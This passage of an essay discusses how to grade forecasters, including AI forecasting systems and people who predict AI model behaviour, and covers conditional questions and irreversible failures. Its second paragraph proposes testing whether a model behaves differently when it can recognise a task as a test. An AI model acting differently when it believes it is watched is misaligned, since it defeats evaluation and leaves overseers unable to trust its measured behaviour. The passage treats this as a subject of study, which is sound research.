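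The same question has come up about AI systems that forecast world events. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, holds that these systems now equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions, and that researchers need to learn how this success "decays" on other kinds. One kind is the conditional question, such as how a Democratic election win would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Only one election outcome will happen, so the forecast for the other can never be graded directly. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that benchmarks rely on questions that sports databases or climate records can answer, while its clients ask about new risks with little data. Good Judgment sells human forecasts and so has an interest in the answer, but evaluators could test its objection by scoring bots and humans on new questions with few precedents and checking whether the bots lose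 more of their accuracy.

For AI models, a more direct experiment would keep the task the same but vary how easily the model can recognise it as a test. The forecaster would predict the model's behaviour in both versions. If the behaviour differs and she predicted the difference, her record now includes a case of the kind the sceptic has in mind. If she missed it, the sceptic has a specific reason to distrust her predictions about models that nobody is checking.

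She can also submit forecasts now for conditions that developers expect to reach later, such as the first year in which a model works for weeks without supervision, and evaluators can grade them once the outcomes are known. This doesn't help if the first failure would be irreversible, because an outcome that proved her wrong would come too late to affect the decision. In that case evaluators can test her only in the nearest conditions where a failure is still recoverable, and anyone who relies on her forecast has to assume that her skill carries over from those conditions to the ones she is forecasting.
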